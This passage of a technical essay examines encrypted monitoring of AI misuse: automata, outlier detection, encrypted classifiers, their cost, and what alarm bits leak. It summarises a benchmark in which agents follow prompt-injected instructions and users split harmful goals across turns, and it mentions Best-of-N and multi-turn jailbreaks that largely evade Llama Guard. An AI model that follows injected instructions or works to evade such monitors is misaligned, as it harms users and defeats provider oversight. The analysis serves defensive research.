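The conversion can also shrink the automaton. The glucose limit required 10,524 states with nine-bit readings, but only 703 when the automaton received a single true-or-false value. The older, TFHE-only system was faster on every rule that both systems could run (0.10 seconds against 0.32), but it ran out of memory on two rules that the combined system could handle.

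The arithmetic part can use a fixed number of past readings. A provider could therefore compute a windowed total in CKKS, compare it with a threshold during the conversion, and use an automaton to detect three days in a row over the threshold. The result goes to whoever holds the private key, which in the paper's driving example is a road sign. The sign warns the driver, but it could also decrypt the cars' positions if it obtained the ciphertexts.

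### Why the number of states matters

Henzinger and colleagues compare their hidden-rule protocol, which uses garbled circuits, with Banno's method. These are the times for a single event:

| Rule | States in automaton | Banno's method | Gates in circuit | Hidden-rule protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count 1s in groups of 500 | 500 | 0.002 seconds | 146 | 0.30 seconds |
| Blood glucose limit | 11,126 | 0.18 seconds (Block) | 118 | 0.24 seconds |
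| Building access | At least 2³² | 10 hours (estimate) | 7,127 | 18.94 seconds |
| 300 software locks | At least 2³⁰⁰ | A million years (estimate) | 5,700 | 19.96 seconds |

An automaton's only memory is its current state, so it needs a separate state for every combination of facts it might have to remember. Each lock can be open or closed, so three locks require 8 states and 300 require 2³⁰⁰, whereas a circuit can store all 300 in 300 bits. The building rule keeps two 16-bit counters, which would require 2³² states.

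The two estimates assume that the running time of Banno's method is proportional to the number of states. That assumption does give about ten hours for the building, but it gives around 10⁷⁷ years for the locks, so the published figure of a million years is far too low. The computation for the locks is impossible with either figure.

The measured times aren't directly comparable, because Banno's team used a much more powerful computer and the two protocols deliver the result to different parties. The ten hours for monitoring a building result from representing a counter as an automaton, which HE doesn't require. The rule only involves checking whether one running count has fallen below another, so a server could keep both counts as ordinary encrypted totals, with a few additions per event and one comparison.

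The sliding window would be even worse, because an automaton that handled it directly would have to store the last 1,000 scores in order to drop the oldest, and those scores have 16¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations. The subtraction method stores 1,000 ciphertexts instead. Fixed buckets are more manageable because the automaton only has to keep a total. It can stop counting at 6,000, so it needs 6,001 states between resets, plus extra states to read each score bit by bit.

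A sensible detector would use encrypted addition for anything it has to count and keep the automaton for the order of a few events.

### Comparing each record with its neighbours

Some misuse may stand out because it resembles nothing else in the log. *Enabling Efficient Privacy-Assured Outlier Detection over Encrypted Incremental Datasets* (Lai, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to find such outliers in a sliding window. The method treats each record as a point in space and counts it as an outlier if it has fewer than a chosen number of neighbours within a chosen distance.

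A trusted gateway splits every record into two secret shares and sends one to each of two servers. The servers compute distances using additions and multiplications on the shares, then use garbled circuits to sort the distances and compare them with the limit. If the servers' operators combine their shares, they can read every record.

In the main test, the window held 400 records with 16 numbers each and moved forward 20 records at a time. A record needed 50 neighbours to count as normal. Building the first window took 35 minutes. Each new record then took 9 seconds to add, so a full step of 20 took three minutes. The system found the same outliers as the equivalent algorithm run on plaintext. At this speed it could process 9,600 records a day, which might be enough for one small customer.

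Finding the neighbours uses most of the resources. For each new record, the servers compute almost 400 distances, then sort them in a circuit that requires about 90 megabytes of communication. Once they have a list of outliers, they can check in 217 milliseconds whether another record is close to one of them.

Both servers learn which records are outliers, and a user who asks about a particular record learns the answer. If the provider ran one server and an independent organisation ran the other, the provider would therefore learn directly which records were outliers. However, a customer that ran the gateway could still leave records out.

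To save time, the system also lets the servers see which records are nearest to each new one. It hides their order and distances because earlier attacks had used such information to reconstruct data. Over time, the servers can still work out which requests resemble each other, and someone who recognises one request might be able to guess the subject of similar ones.

Best-of-N jailbreaking would produce requests with unusually many neighbours, the opposite of outliers. A detector could reverse the comparison and raise an alarm when a request has more than, say, 200 near-copies. It would need to measure distances and count how many fall below a limit, but not sort them, which should take less computation. Someone would first have to turn each prompt into a list of numbers that puts similar prompts close together.

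### Revealing only the total

*Streamforce* (Dinh and Datta, 2013) uses encryption that lets a recipient decrypt the total for a window but none of the records in it. The data owner adds a random mask to every value, choosing the masks so that those in each window add up to the recipient's key.

Suppose the window holds three requests, the key is 50 and the arithmetic wraps round at 100. The owner hides scores of 4, 9 and 8 by adding masks of 31, 77 and 42, which gives ciphertexts of 35, 86 and 50. The masks add up to 150, which wraps round to 50, the key. The ciphertexts add up to 171, which wraps round to 71, and subtracting the key gives the correct total of 21.

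In the real scheme, these numbers are exponents in a large mathematical group, and a second layer of encryption keeps the cloud server from reading anything. The server combines the ciphertexts, and the authorised recipient learns the total. If a customer encrypted its log this way, the provider could be the recipient and wouldn't need the customer's help to decrypt each result. But the provider would learn the exact total instead of a yes or no.

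Despite the name "sliding-window encryption", each window in Streamforce starts where the previous one ended, like the daily buckets above. Overlapping windows would let the recipient compare successive totals and learn about individual records. The same problem arises if one recipient has keys for windows of two and three requests, because subtracting the first two-request total from the first three-request total gives the third request's score. The security proofs therefore cover only combinations in which every window size is a multiple of the smallest.

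On a cloud server, the system handled about 250 records a second when it only had to select records from one stream. Esper, the software it was built on, could process over a million a second without encryption. Dinh and Datta call their figure "embarrassingly low", but point out that fitness trackers and weather stations may send only one reading every few minutes. The data owner needed about half a second to encrypt each record, or more than four seconds with the version that masks each record separately for eight window sizes. With that slower version, a business that sends thousands of requests an hour would need several processors just to encrypt its log.

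### One person, several accounts

Each of these windows covers a single log. To catch someone who spreads requests over accounts at several customers, a detector has to link the accounts and then combine their scores.

The first part may need no cryptography for accounts that customers hold with the provider, since the provider usually knows who pays for them. The users of a customer's app are harder to match, because often only the customer knows their email addresses or where they connect from.

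Matching users with ordinary HE takes a lot of computation. Comparing 10,000 users at one company with 10,000 at another takes 100 million equality tests. Even with 32,768 tests in each ciphertext, that is more than 3,000 rounds of comparison. Both companies' data would also have to be encrypted under the same key.

Streamforce instead uses deterministic encryption, which always turns the same identifier into the same ciphertext under a given key. Each company's key has two parts, one shared by both companies and one private. The server can't match the companies' ciphertexts at first because the private parts differ. An authorised recipient who has both private parts can send the server two numbers that cancel them out, and the server can then match equal identifiers.

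This is fast, but it reveals every match, including matches from the many innocent people who use both companies' apps. A company that worked with the server could also learn every IPv4 address in the other company's log. There are only about 4.3 billion such addresses, so it could encrypt all of them under its own key and look for matches.

A server also can't add scores encrypted under unrelated keys. In the combined CKKS and TFHE system, several clients can encrypt their data with one public key, but the holder of the private key could then read all of their logs. Splitting the private key between the companies would prevent this, as would the kind of secret sharing that the three companies used earlier to add their counts.

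A window of the last 1,000 requests also requires the companies to put their requests in a single order, which separate logs don't provide. Henzinger's protocols require the same ordering, and the researchers leave systems with several monitored parties as an open problem. Hourly subtotals would be easier to combine, since the companies' clocks would only need to agree roughly. But if someone uses a different email address, payment card and connection for each account, the companies have no identifier to match. The detector would then have to link the accounts by what the person writes, which again requires the computationally intensive search for neighbours.

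## Recognising misuse in text, and what it costs under encryption

A classifier has to produce each risk score before a sliding window can add up a thousand of them. Scoring a request means judging what its author is trying to do, which is hard even when the text is readable and takes far more computation when it is encrypted.

### Unusual requests and harmful requests

Suppose a bank hires a security tester to try to break into its systems. In one night the tester sends four hundred requests, all approved by the bank, about software weaknesses and ways to stay unnoticed. An outlier detector such as the one Lai and colleagues built would probably flag them, because nothing else in the bank's log looks like them.

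Now suppose another user is preparing a fraud. This person asks two or three relevant questions a week, each of which a student might ask, and otherwise uses the model for emails and spreadsheet formulas. The number of requests, their timing and their distance from neighbouring requests all look ordinary, but together the answers could help the person carry out the fraud.

An anomaly detector measures how far a request lies from the others, and here it ranks the two users in the wrong order. Changing the threshold doesn't help, because any threshold low enough to flag the patient user also flags the tester, along with everyone else who has an unusual job or hobby. Anomaly detection would otherwise suit encrypted monitoring, since it needs only distances and counts. It remains useful when the misuse is itself a change in behaviour, such as a stolen login that suddenly becomes busy at night.

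For most other misuse, the rule has to depend on what the text means. Even that won't fully settle whether the tester is misusing the model, because the permission to attack is in a contract, not in the log.

### Monitors that can read everything

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tests how well monitors detect misuse when they have full access to plaintext. The benchmark contains about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. In some, a user splits a harmful goal into a series of requests, usually about seven, that look innocent separately. In others, the user is innocent, but the agent opens a document or email containing malicious instructions, an attack called prompt injection. The rest are controls, in which the task is harmless or the agent refuses to do the harmful part.

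The researchers tried 17 configurations of monitor, most of them language models that write a few sentences of reasoning and then give a suspicion score from 1 to 10. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a random harmful transcript scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1. These are results for four configurations that used Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight model from Google:

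| What the monitor judges | AUC, split requests | Caught | Caught in time | AUC, prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message, seen alone | 0.904 | 78% | 33% | 0.921 |
| The intent of the whole conversation | 0.960 | 96% | 17% | 0.521 |
| The agent's latest action, with the whole conversation as context | 0.952 | 94% | 43% | 0.985 |
| Suspicious passages that another model call has picked out | 0.953 | 93% | 50% | 0.990 |

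The two middle columns refer to split requests. They allow each monitor to flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

Giving the monitor the whole conversation reduced the share of attacks it missed from 22% to between 4% and 7%, which supports the providers' claim that some misuse shows only across several requests. But a monitor with no memory still caught 78%, more than that claim might suggest. One likely reason is that the agent's messages usually include some reasoning about the task, so a single message can reveal much of what came before.

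The monitor that classified the conversation's intent did no better than chance on prompt injection. The controls contain the same malicious instructions as the harmful transcripts and differ only in whether the agent follows them. A monitor therefore has to assess what the agent does, not just how alarming the text sounds.

"Caught in time" means the monitor's first alarm fell inside the harm window. The window opens when the agent first commits to doing something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. In one transcript the window runs from message 25 to message 68, so an alarm at message 1 is too early and one at message 71 is too late. The typical window lasts ten messages for split requests and two for prompt injection.

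Even the best monitor raised the alarm within the window in only half of the split-request attacks, and nearly all the misses were too early. These figures are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose each threshold using the same transcripts they tested it on. Choosing it on separate transcripts lowered Gemma's results by about 12 percentage points on average.

Raising an alarm early means accusing someone of something that hasn't happened yet. Many of the 21 early alarms the researchers examined concerned preparatory steps that did no direct harm, and one followed a conversation with no harmful content. A reviewer who can read the log can decide to wait, but a provider that receives only one bit can't tell an early alarm from a timely one.

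The monitors also handled refusals badly. With most of the models tested, the monitors that judge actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of the transcripts in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. A provider may want to know about some of these users, since they may try again, but it would also receive many alarms about harm that its own model had already prevented.

Real logs are probably harder than this benchmark. A single model wrote all the agents' replies, and each transcript covers one continuous task, whereas the patient fraudster spreads questions over months of unrelated conversations. Pramod and colleagues also warn that good results don't show that a monitor can withstand deliberate evasion.

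### A million users and a hundred misusers

A false-positive rate of 10% is fine for comparing monitors but hopeless for running one. Suppose a provider has a million users, of whom 100 are misusing the model, and its rule catches 95% of those. (The figure of 100 is only for illustration.)

| False-positive rate | Misusers caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
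| 10% | 95 | 99,990 | About 1 in 1,050 |
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | About 1 in 106 |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | About 1 in 2 |

The 0.01% false-alarm rate in the last row is optimistic. The monitors in the benchmark caught around 95% of split-request attacks but flagged up to 10% of harmless transcripts, a thousand times that rate. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but catch fewer misusers. The table also assumes that the provider runs the rule only once. If it runs the rule every day and false alarms occur at random, a daily rate of 0.01% produces about 3,000 false alarms in a month.

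Even checking whether a rule is this accurate is difficult. The benchmark has 583 harmless transcripts to compare with the split-request attacks, so a single false alarm gives a rate of 0.17%. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.01%, a provider would need to run the rule on about 30,000 harmless logs without a false alarm, and someone would have to read those logs to be sure they were harmless.

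Combining a classifier's judgements over a sliding window of requests can make detection much more accurate. *HE-Guardrail* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, wrongly rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts (1.83%). At that rate, it will flag about two of every hundred requests from a harmless user. A rule that requires ten flags in a hundred requests would wrongly accuse about 16 in a million such users, and would catch 99.8% of misusers whose requests each have a 20% chance of being flagged.

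That calculation assumes that the classifier's mistakes are independent. With the security tester they aren't, because whatever makes the classifier misjudge one of the tester's requests will make it misjudge most of the others. Combining the results over the window then turns a weak suspicion into a high-confidence false alarm.

The window doesn't help to detect an attacker who works towards a harmful answer over several turns either. In the same tests, Llama Guard flagged only 1.5% of such sessions, slightly below its rate for harmless prompts, so adding up a hundred of these judgements would not expose the attacker.

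When reviewers can read flagged logs, 10,000 false alarms are mainly a staffing problem. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take about 830 hours, or roughly a month's work for five people. A provider that cannot read the logs has much worse options. It could suspend everyone flagged, which at a 1% false-positive rate would mean suspending about 10,000 innocent people to stop 95 misusers. It could also ignore the alarms, or raise the threshold until it catches only the most obvious misusers.

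The provider could also ask the customer to investigate, unless the suspect is the customer or a home user who deals with the provider directly. A home user could at least appeal.

Without reviewers, the provider would also find it harder to improve the rule, because reviewers' decisions show which alarms were wrong. The provider might never notice, for example, that its rule flags every nurse who asks about overdoses. The rule would probably be less accurate as a result, even though it would need to be far more accurate with no reviewer checking its alarms.

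### Running a classifier on ciphertext

Encryption itself reduces accuracy very little. Min and colleagues ran Llama Guard and two other safety classifiers on encrypted prompts, and the decisions matched those on plaintext 99.7% of the time. A 0.3% disagreement rate would still matter at scale, since it is thirty times the false-positive rate in the last row of the table above.

Their system also makes the encrypted refusal discussed earlier work in practice. The classifier produces an encrypted number *g*, close to 1 for a safe prompt and close to 0 for a harmful one. If *Y* is the model's answer and *R* is a standard refusal, the server returns

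*g*·*Y* + (1 − *g*)·*R* + noise

The server adds noise because *g* is approximate and may be 0.01 when it should be 0. Without the noise, the user would then receive the refusal with a faint copy of the forbidden answer mixed in. The server scales the noise by 1 − *g*, so it hides the faint copy but hardly affects a permitted answer. On two Nvidia H200 graphics processors (GPUs), the classifier finished before the model had written its 200-token reply, so it added no delay.

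The server never learns *g*, so it blocks the answer without raising an alarm. It also blocks little. With Llama Guard, the average success rate of six kinds of attack fell from 11.0% to 7.1%, and for the attacks spread over several turns it fell only from 16.3% to 16.2%. This weakness comes from the classifier, because the plaintext version makes nearly the same decisions.

Time is a much bigger obstacle than accuracy. Most modern language models are transformers, which process text as tokens, or pieces of words. A forward pass runs the text through the whole network once. A classifier needs only one pass because the output directly gives the classification, while a chatbot needs another pass for each token it generates.

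Most tests of encrypted transformers use BERT-Base or Llama-3-8B. BERT-Base is a small model from 2018 that developers often turn into a classifier. It has 110 million parameters (adjustable numbers), while Llama-3-8B has 8 billion and can hold a conversation. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) and *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) both report running the two models with the work split across up to eight GPUs. *Scaling Long-Sequence Homomorphic Encrypted Transformer Inference via Hybrid Parallelism on Multi-GPU Systems* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2026) focuses on longer texts, using a system called AEGIS.

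*FESC* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) replaced the transformer with Mamba, whose workload grows in proportion to the length of the text, and used MPC for part of the calculation. *Cachemir* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) timed a model's components separately and added the results to estimate how long the model takes to write one token.

| Measured by | Model | Tokens | Nvidia GPUs | Seconds | Work timed |
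|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayashankar and colleagues | BERT-Base | 128 | 1 B200 | 28.3 | One forward pass |
| | BERT-Base | 128 | 8 B200 | 8.8 | One forward pass |
| | Llama-3-8B | 128 | 8 B200 | 43 | One forward pass |
| You and colleagues | BERT-Base | 128 (presumed) | 1 H100 | 15.0 | One forward pass |
| | BERT-Base | 128 (presumed) | 8 H100 | 4.94 | One forward pass |
| | Llama-3-8B | 128 | 8 H100 | 25.3 | One forward pass |
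| Gong and colleagues | BERT-Base | 128 | 4 A100 | 192.8 | One forward pass |
| | BERT-Base | 2,048 | 4 A100 | 5,036 | One forward pass |
| Zhu and colleagues | Mamba, 12 layers | 2,048 | 1 A100 | 4,638 | One forward pass |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 512 | 1 A100 | 97 | One generated token |

(You and colleagues don't state the length of the BERT-Base input, but they use the program from an earlier system, THOR, that other teams list at 128 tokens.)

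The software is improving quickly. THOR took 602 seconds to run BERT-Base on one A100 in 2025, and You and colleagues reduced this to 24.6 seconds on the same type of GPU. Running times also vary a great deal between teams. Themis, an open-source system built by Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), took 366 seconds for a 128-token pass on one H100, while the system built by You and colleagues took 94.5 seconds.

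Running a model on plaintext is still thousands of times faster than running it under encryption. Jayashankar and colleagues measured 0.005 seconds for BERT-Base on one B200 without encryption and 28.3 seconds with it, a factor of about 5,700. For Llama-3-8B the factor was about 12,000. The faster encrypted BERT-Base program by You and colleagues takes about 2,100 times as long as the plaintext model on an H100. All these comparisons use one text at a time. A GPU can usually process many short plaintexts together, which would widen the gap.

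Encrypted texts can also be processed in batches, but the results take a long time to arrive. *MOAI* (2026) reports an average of 2.36 minutes per 128-token input for BERT on a GPU, in a batch of 256, so the whole batch takes about ten hours. That would be too long for a live chatbot but acceptable for checking the previous day's log.

Longer texts are a more serious problem. In Gong and colleagues' tests, 16 times as much text took 26 times as long, because a transformer compares every token with every other. Mamba avoids most of this disproportionate increase, but still took 77 minutes to process 2,048 tokens, or about three pages.

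Generating tokens under encryption is also too slow for the monitors that did best in the plaintext benchmark. At Yu and colleagues' speed, a monitor that writes 100 tokens of reasoning before giving a score would need about 2.7 hours per judgement. A monitor that works on ciphertext therefore has to be a classifier that gives its verdict without generating text.

MPC can be much faster when two organisations run it over a good connection. *FuseFSS* (2026) reports about 1.15 seconds for BERT-Base with 128 tokens, using two servers with one GPU each. That time excludes preparing fresh key material, apparently about 14 gigabytes for each text. The user also has to trust the two organisations not to combine their shares.

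MPC timings depend heavily on test conditions. An earlier system called SIGMA took 1.61 seconds in the *FuseFSS* tests, but Zhu and colleagues put it at 7.8 minutes for the same model and input length, after adjusting for their network. The difference presumably comes from the network and from how much of the preparation each team counted. Zhu and colleagues' own system, which combines HE and MPC, exchanges 73.8 gigabytes to process one 2,048-token text, and the network capacity for that may be harder to provide than the GPU.

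### Checking a million exchanges a day

These timings allow a rough estimate of what it would cost to check a million exchanges a day with a small encrypted classifier. The estimate makes the following assumptions:

1. Each exchange, including both request and response, is 128 tokens long, or about a hundred English words.
2. The classifier is BERT-Base, already trained to recognise misuse. It reads each exchange once, in 15.0 seconds on one H100.
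3. The GPUs are busy day and night, so exchanges can wait in a queue.
4. Encryption, storage and the final comparison with a threshold cost nothing.
5. An H100 costs $3 an hour. This is an assumed price, not a quotation.

A million exchanges then take 15 million GPU-seconds, or about 4,170 GPU-hours. To process them in a day, the provider needs 174 GPUs, which cost about $12,500, or 1.25 cents per exchange. In plaintext, at 0.007 seconds per exchange, a single GPU would finish in under two hours for about $6.

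A hospital or a law firm might accept paying a cent per exchange, but that cost would be very hard to justify for a free chatbot. A provider with a billion exchanges a day would need 174,000 GPUs.

The first assumption is the weakest, because a single exchange with an AI agent can run to thousands of tokens. If processing time grew with length as it did in Gong and colleagues' tests, the provider would need about 4,500 GPUs to classify exchanges of 2,048 tokens, at a cost of 33 cents per exchange. Splitting each exchange into sixteen pieces would reduce this to about 2,800 GPUs, but the classifier would then process each piece without the context of the others. Using Llama-3-8B instead of BERT-Base would take about 1,100 GPUs even for exchanges of 128 tokens.

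A much simpler classifier might be enough. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for chatbot behaviour that may cause psychological harm when repeated, such as encouraging a user to replace human relationships. They converted each response into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers representing its meaning, and trained a classifier that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. It scored 0.744 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.771 for a large language model acting as judge.

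HE is well suited to weighted sums. If a ciphertext holds one embedding, the server needs one multiplication, then twelve rotations to add up the products. Yu and colleagues timed a calculation with 52 rotations at 0.61 seconds on a server without a GPU, so twelve should take roughly 0.14 seconds. A million sums would then need two such servers for most of a day, instead of 174 GPUs.

However, another language model has to produce the embedding. Running that model on ciphertext would bring back most of the computation, so someone has to compute the embedding from plaintext.

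Akpinar and colleagues got their best result, 0.791, by screening every response with the simple classifier and sending only suspicious ones to the judge. On a collection of real chatbot conversations, this avoided 97.1% of the calls to the judge. A server working on ciphertext would save nothing from this or any other quick first check.

### Scoring in plaintext and counting in ciphertext

If the model itself runs on plaintext, the provider can avoid nearly all of this cost with a hybrid design:

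1. The model answers the request in the usual way.
2. A classifier on the same server reads the exchange and gives it a risk score from 0 to 15.
3. The server encrypts the score with a key that the provider can't use alone, then deletes the text and the readable score.
4. The monitoring server adds the encrypted score to the account's window total and compares the total with a threshold.
5. The provider and the customer together decrypt one bit, the alarm.

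The most computationally demanding step, reading the text, now takes a few thousandths of a second. The provider could even run one of the large monitors that write out their reasoning. The encrypted computation consists of additions and an occasional comparison. At about 100 kilobytes per ciphertext, a million scores a day take up 100 gigabytes. Keeping only hourly subtotals would reduce this for busy accounts.

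A scorer running beside a chatbot can also read the earlier messages in a conversation, because the chatbot normally receives them along with each new one. Within a conversation, the provider can therefore use the same methods as a monitor with full access. The provider needs the encrypted window only to connect separate conversations.

The hybrid loses information about that connection. In Houze's example, the two questions come in separate conversations. Nothing in the first question would lead the classifier to give it a high score, and its text is gone by the time the second arrives.

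The server could store encrypted labels as well as a score, such as a 1 for any request about a software weakness. An encrypted automaton could then detect labels that occur in a suspicious order, but only in patterns the designers anticipated. Storing encrypted embeddings would be more flexible, because the provider could apply a new weighted sum to last month's log. Ten embeddings fit into a ciphertext with 32,768 slots, so the storage is manageable. But if the key leaked, embeddings would reveal much more than scores.

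Deleting all the text would also worsen the problem of false alarms, since neither the provider nor the customer could check whether an alarm was right. The customer should therefore keep its own copy of the log, encrypted under a key only it can use.

Even if a provider deletes the text, a month of readable scores and labels shows who asked about violence or drugs, and on which days. An employee could search them, and a court could demand a list of everyone above a certain score. Encrypting the scores and labels takes little computation and prevents both unless the customer cooperates.

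In return, the customer has to trust the provider's servers to delete the readable scores as well as the prompts, and to run the agreed classifier. A score from 0 to 15 can hold four bits of information about anything in the exchange, and the customer, who sees only a ciphertext, can't tell whether it contains the agreed score. Like other encrypted storage, the hybrid protects old records, but it doesn't stop a provider from secretly changing the second or third step.

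Running the classifier on ciphertext wouldn't fix this, because a dishonest provider can still copy any prompt that its model processes in plaintext. Using the 174 GPUs starts to make sense when the model also runs on ciphertext, or when the monitoring organisation, such as an outside auditor, has never had the plaintext.

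## What the alarms reveal

In the hybrid design, the provider and the customer together decrypt a single bit, and it is easy to conclude that the provider learns next to nothing. The argument would be:

1. Cryptography hides everything except the alarm.
2. An alarm is one bit, which is too little to reveal anything about a conversation.
3. The bit concerns misuse, so people who use the model properly have nothing to fear from it.
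4. A system that reveals only alarms is therefore private.

Security proofs support only a narrower version of the first claim. They show that the provider learns only the agreed output and what can be inferred from it. Even a protocol that outputs the complete log could meet this standard, so privacy depends on the choice of output, which the proofs don't assess.

### How much one bit can carry

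In information theory, an event with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits of information when it happens. Suppose an account has a 0.001 chance of raising an alarm in each round. A round without an alarm carries only 0.0014 bits, but an alarm carries about 10. The average is

0.001 × 9.97 + 0.999 × 0.0014 ≈ 0.011 bits per round

A year of daily checks reveals only about four bits per account on average, which supports the argument. But an alarm that singles out one log in a thousand reveals about ten bits. Suppose one user in a thousand has asked about a particular disease, and a rule detects such questions without mistakes. An alarm then raises the provider's estimate of the chance that a user has asked from 0.1% to 100%.

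A misuse rule's errors protect users' privacy less than they might seem to, because the provider learns for certain that a log matched the rule even when the alarm is false. In the earlier example of a million users and 100 misusers, a rule with a recall (the share of misusers it catches) of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% raises about 1,095 alarms, of which only 95 are correct. If the rule flags questions about overdoses, the provider learns that all 1,095 users asked about them, including many nurses.

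A rule that raises an alarm half the time reveals one bit per round, almost 90 times the average above. In a protocol that carries a hidden state from one round to the next, the rule could copy a password into the state and reveal the password one bit at a time. A random password of eight keyboard characters would take 53 rounds. A customer could notice that half the rounds were raising alarms only if it received the alarms too.

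### Comparing one window with the next

Releasing a sliding-window total instead of an alarm reveals far more, because successive totals differ only by the request that entered and the one that left. Here is a window of three requests:

| Request | Hidden score | Released total | What the recipient can calculate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
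| 4 | 14 | 15 | 15 − 3 + 2 = 14 |
| 5 | 0 | 15 | 15 − 15 + 0 = 0 |

While the window is filling up, the recipient can work out each new score by subtracting the previous total from the current one. Once it is full, the recipient already knows the score that is leaving and can work out the one that has entered. This works just as well with a window of 1,000. Even someone who sees only two consecutive totals, such as 4,210 and then 4,224, knows that the new request scored at least 14, because the old one can't have scored less than zero.

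An alarm hides the total score, but someone who can add to that total can influence when the alarm goes off. Suppose several employees share an account that raises an alarm when the day's scores reach 6,000, and their manager receives the alarms. Early in the morning, the manager uses the account to send 400 requests whose scores, which the manager knows, add up to 5,999. The next request from anyone else that scores above zero will raise the alarm.

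A dishonest server can learn the exact total without sending any requests. It adds a number of its choice to the encrypted total before the comparison, which has the same effect as lowering the threshold. A window of 1,000 scores has 15,001 possible totals, and each alarm can rule out half of those that remain, so fourteen are enough to find the right one. The customer has to help decrypt all fourteen, but they look like any other alarms.

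The customer can limit both problems by agreeing to decrypt only one alarm a day, for windows that don't overlap. But an attacker can then split a burst across midnight.

### Who decides what counts as misuse

Suppose the server applies a weighted sum to an encrypted embedding with 3,072 numbers. One set of weights detects questions about weapons, and another detects mentions of an opposition politician. Both take the same multiplications and rotations, use ciphertexts of the same size and produce a one-bit alarm. Switching from one to the other therefore requires no extra computation, and someone watching the computation from outside couldn't tell which was in use. Whoever chooses the weights decides what the provider learns.

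Cryptographers and governments have argued for years about the same problem in encrypted messaging. In August 2021 Apple proposed a form of client-side scanning, in which software on a person's device checks content before it is encrypted. The device would compare photos bound for iCloud with a list of fingerprints of known child abuse images. Each fingerprint on the list had to come from child-protection organisations in two jurisdictions. Apple would learn of matches only once there were at least thirty, and would then have a person review low-resolution copies of the matching photos. Some very capable cryptographers designed this system, which was close to an alarm with a threshold on an encrypted log.

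Apple later withdrew the plan. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues argued in *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021) that such a scanner will find whatever is on its list. A government could identify dissidents simply by adding pictures of protest figures, such as religious leaders, to the list. Apple could lower the threshold of thirty matches under pressure, and two friendly governments, such as Russia and Belarus, could get around the requirement for two jurisdictions. An attacker could also alter a real abuse image so that its fingerprint matched an unrelated photo, and anyone who inspected the altered image would see only abuse material.

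This kind of expansion has a precedent. In 2009 China required a program called Green Dam on all new PCs. The authorities advertised it as a pornography filter, but Abelson and colleagues write that it also searched for phrases such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned spiritual movement, and reported them.

Levy and Robinson (2022) give the best reply from supporters of scanning in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms*. Both worked for GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, though they wrote that the paper was not government policy. They propose that child-protection charities agree on a single list of images and publish one short code calculated from all of them. A query would fail if the list no longer matched the code, and outside auditors would check that the list contained only abuse images.

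They also rely on people to review each match, starting with a moderator at the company, then a national clearing house, then a law enforcement agency. In 2021 Britain's National Crime Agency received 102,842 reports from the American clearing house and referred 20,038 to local police. Moderators could also notice if someone secretly added unrelated images to the list, such as pictures of cats, because those images would start appearing among the matches.

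This is a good answer for known images. An auditor can tell by looking whether a picture belongs on the list, and Levy and Robinson cite private tests in which PhotoDNA, a widely used matching program, had a false-positive rate of about one in 50 billion. But Anderson (2022) points out in *Chat Control or Child Protection?* that the laws then proposed in Britain and the EU were also meant to counter terrorist recruitment, which usually requires judging text.

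For text, Abelson and colleagues describe a list of about 5,000 words that Europol uses, including slang for drugs and guns. They expect that scanning everyone's messages for such words would flag many hunters, gun collectors and writers. A modern classifier is more accurate but harder to audit. Auditors can use a published hash to check that its millions of weights haven't changed, but they can't tell just by reading the weights whether the classifier also responds to a politician's name.

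An alarm-only system protects the log's contents by hiding them from moderators. This also removes one of the best checks on the detection rule, because moderators are the people most likely to notice when it flags the wrong pictures, such as cats. Levy and Robinson concede that someone who manipulates the detector can still learn from its yes-or-no output alone who is sending a certain kind of picture, which they call "unauthorized tracking".

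They also object that the police can't do much with an alarm that comes without content. They imagine an officer receiving a tip that an AI has flagged someone as "probably involved in something dodgy", with no explanation or evidence. Such a tip can put someone under suspicion, but in their view it almost certainly wouldn't justify surveillance or an arrest.

A provider that can read its logs can also search them for politicians, and can learn far more when it finds them. Encrypted monitoring still improves privacy, but it doesn't restrict the provider to looking for misuse.

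### Timing, length and account data

The metadata around the ciphertexts also reveals information beyond the alarm itself. A server storing an encrypted log can see which account each record belongs to, when it arrived and how large it is. Someone who sees a law firm's activity triple one weekend may guess that a deal is close.

The timing of the homomorphic computation reveals little, because the server performs the same operations whatever the log contains. Text length is harder to hide. Padding every exchange to the same length would hide it, but an encrypted classifier would then take as long to process a short question as the longest exchange.

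The hybrid design avoids this problem because it stores a score, which takes up the same space for a one-line question as for a fifty-page contract. If the server keeps one encrypted subtotal for every hour, including hours without requests, the stored records don't show when anyone was active either.

If the server checks the total after every request, the time of an alarm also reveals which request pushed the total over the threshold, whereas a daily check reveals only the day it happened.

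Account data can be informative even without message content. Levy and Robinson give the example of a new account that contacts many users who appear to be children, most of whom reject it. The account's owner may be starting to groom children, but could also be sending spam. A provider that runs the model sees most account data anyway when it answers requests, so hiding that data matters more in stored records and from outside monitors.

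### How a decrypted result can expose the key

A more surprising leak comes from CKKS, the homomorphic scheme for approximate arithmetic. In the example with secret key (3, 7), the first ciphertext was *a* = (412, 85) and *b* = 35, and *b* − *a*·*s* came to 204. An exact scheme rounds this to 2, but CKKS treats the noise as part of an approximate answer and would return something like 2.04.

Those extra digits are dangerous in the hands of anyone who also has the ciphertext. Subtracting 204 from 35 gives −169, which wraps round to 831, so the two secret numbers must satisfy

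412*s*₁ + 85*s*₂ = 831 (mod 1,000)

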